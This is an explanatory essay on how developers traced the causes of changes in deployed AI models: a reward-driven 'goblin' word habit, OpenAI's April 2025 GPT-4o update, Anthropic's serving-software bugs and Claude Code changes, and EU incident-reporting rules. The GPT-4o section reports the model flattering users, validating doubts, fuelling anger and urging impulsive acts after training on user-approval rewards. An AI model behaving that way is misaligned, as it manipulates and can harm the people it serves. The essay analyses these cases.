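Ten samples are far too few to reliably find a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its replies, ten replies will contain none 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The prompts also didn't test what users had noticed, because a model that calls software bugs "little goblins" might not name a goblin when asked for an animal.

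Better prompts and more samples could have confirmed the habit, as LM Arena's traffic did, but identifying the reward required scored outputs from training, which only OpenAI had. Alexander's guess was the closest, but there was little reason in the public evidence to prefer it to the others.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

In the goblin case, OpenAI had to find out why a number had risen. A year earlier, it had released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, even though the update's numbers looked good. The update reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

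OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

An A/B test with random assignment estimates the causal effect of switching to the new version on whatever the developer measures. OpenAI's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses, and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all of these, so the favourable result may have been correct without showing that the update was good for users. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy.

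The update's training also included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The A/B test therefore partly measured what the training had encouraged, which is the same problem as training on the test task.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, since the rollback reversed the whole update at once. But OpenAI published no rate of sycophancy before, during or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

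The rollback can't show which part of the update caused the sycophancy. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that involved several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

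Suppose the main reward gives a flattering reply 1 point less than an honest one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.4 points. With any one change, the honest reply still scores 0.6 points higher, but with all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. A company that tested the changes one at a time would find no problem.

If OpenAI's account is right, removing any one of the three changes would have prevented the sycophancy, so the question of which change caused it has no simple answer. The useful experiment is to retrain the model with each change removed in turn from the full update. The changes were part of post-training, so this would take much less compute than repeating the whole training process. OpenAI does not report doing this. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which makes the new reward a plausible contributor.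 It also says that it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

### Faults in the serving software

A model can get worse without any new training. In August 2025, users began reporting poorer responses from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping bugs in the software and hardware that run the models:

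- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs.
- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. English questions could receive answers with Thai or Chinese characters in them.
- **Faulty token selection.** At about the same time, new code for choosing the next token triggered a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips.

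The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the error much more common, and in the worst hour two days later it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

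A fault like this can easily go unnoticed in an average. Suppose Claude normally succeeds on 80% of tasks but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall success rate falls by about 0.3 percentage points. An evaluator would need roughly 125,000 tasks from each period for that fall to equal two standard errors. If 16% of requests are affected, the rate falls by 6.4 points, and about 350 tasks from each period would be enough. Neither sample would reveal the fault if the evaluator ran the tests on servers that worked properly. Anthropic says its evaluations failed to detect the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company now plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

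The causal evidence here is better than in the other cases because engineers can change one piece of software without changing the model's weights. For the compiler bug, they wrote a short program that reproduced the error but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They could also compare platforms, since the two TPU bugs did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' services.

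Even so, the engineers first identified only part of the cause. In December 2024, they had noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and had added a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. In August they corrected this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug. That bug sometimes made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

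The extent of the damage remains somewhat uncertain. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and found reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), ten minutes before announcing there that it had identified the root causes. It doesn't estimate how many of the complaints each bug caused.

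### Several product changes that looked like one

Something similar happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the product faster. A software change on 26 March introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for a while. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep responses short. The three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

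The underlying programming interface was not affected, which suggested that the cause was in the product around the model rather than the model itself. A change to a system prompt is also easy to undo and test. According to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*, ablation tests after the complaints showed that the instruction had lowered quality by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's usual evaluations had been too narrow to detect this.

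Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and less likely to research it first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims. Her data were still much better suited to detecting a change than a handful of test prompts, because they came from real work over an extended period and recorded what Claude did before it answered. But she could not tell whether the model or its settings had changed, because either would alter the same logs.

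### What EU incident reports must say about causes

In these cases the developers chose to publish their explanations. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Recital 115, in the Act's introductory text, describes this duty as applying when the development or use of a model "causes a serious incident".

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out what a report should contain. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

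Signatories must describe the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident. They must also provide a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including at least the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safety measures. The code doesn't specifically mention training data or rewards, though either could be a contributing factor.

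The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start this process. The first report must include the chain of events, but the root cause analysis can come in later updates, which are due at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, or in the final report, due within 60 days of its resolution. The reporting template that the Commission published in November 2025 follows the same list of information (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose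 AI models*, 2025).

High-risk AI systems are a separate category under the Act and have their own reporting rule. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that regulations such as the AI Act require companies to document causal chains rigorously and to supply causal evidence with their incident reports. The code, however, requires information only to the best of the company's knowledge and lets the company record what it does not yet know. It doesn't require ablations or placebo controls for a root cause analysis. An explanation as tentative as OpenAI's early assessment of GPT-4o might therefore be acceptable, provided the company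 had investigated and had no better explanation.

The goblins would not count as a serious incident, and neither would most poor answers from a badly configured server. A sycophantic update could count if it contributed to serious harm to someone's mental health. The company would then have to explain how the model contributed to that harm, which is a different question from why sycophancy had become more common across millions of conversations.

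### The cases compared

| Case | Statistic | Causal evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in OpenAI's models, 2025–26 | "Goblin" up 175% after GPT-5.1; Nerdy gave 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions | The reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets; mentions fell when OpenAI retired the personality | No retraining without the reward; its share of the rise is unknown |
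| Sycophancy in GPT-4o, April 2025 | Favourable evaluations and A/B tests; no published sycophancy rate | OpenAI restored the previous version and described it as more balanced | Which changes, or which combination, caused the problem |
| Degraded Claude responses, August–September 2025 | Misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Engineers reproduced the compiler bug and fixed or reversed the faulty software | Whether the compiler bug affected Sonnet 4; how many complaints each bug caused |
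| Degraded Claude Code, March–April 2026 | 3% drop in quality from one prompt instruction | Ablation of the instruction; Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes | How much each change contributed to what users noticed |
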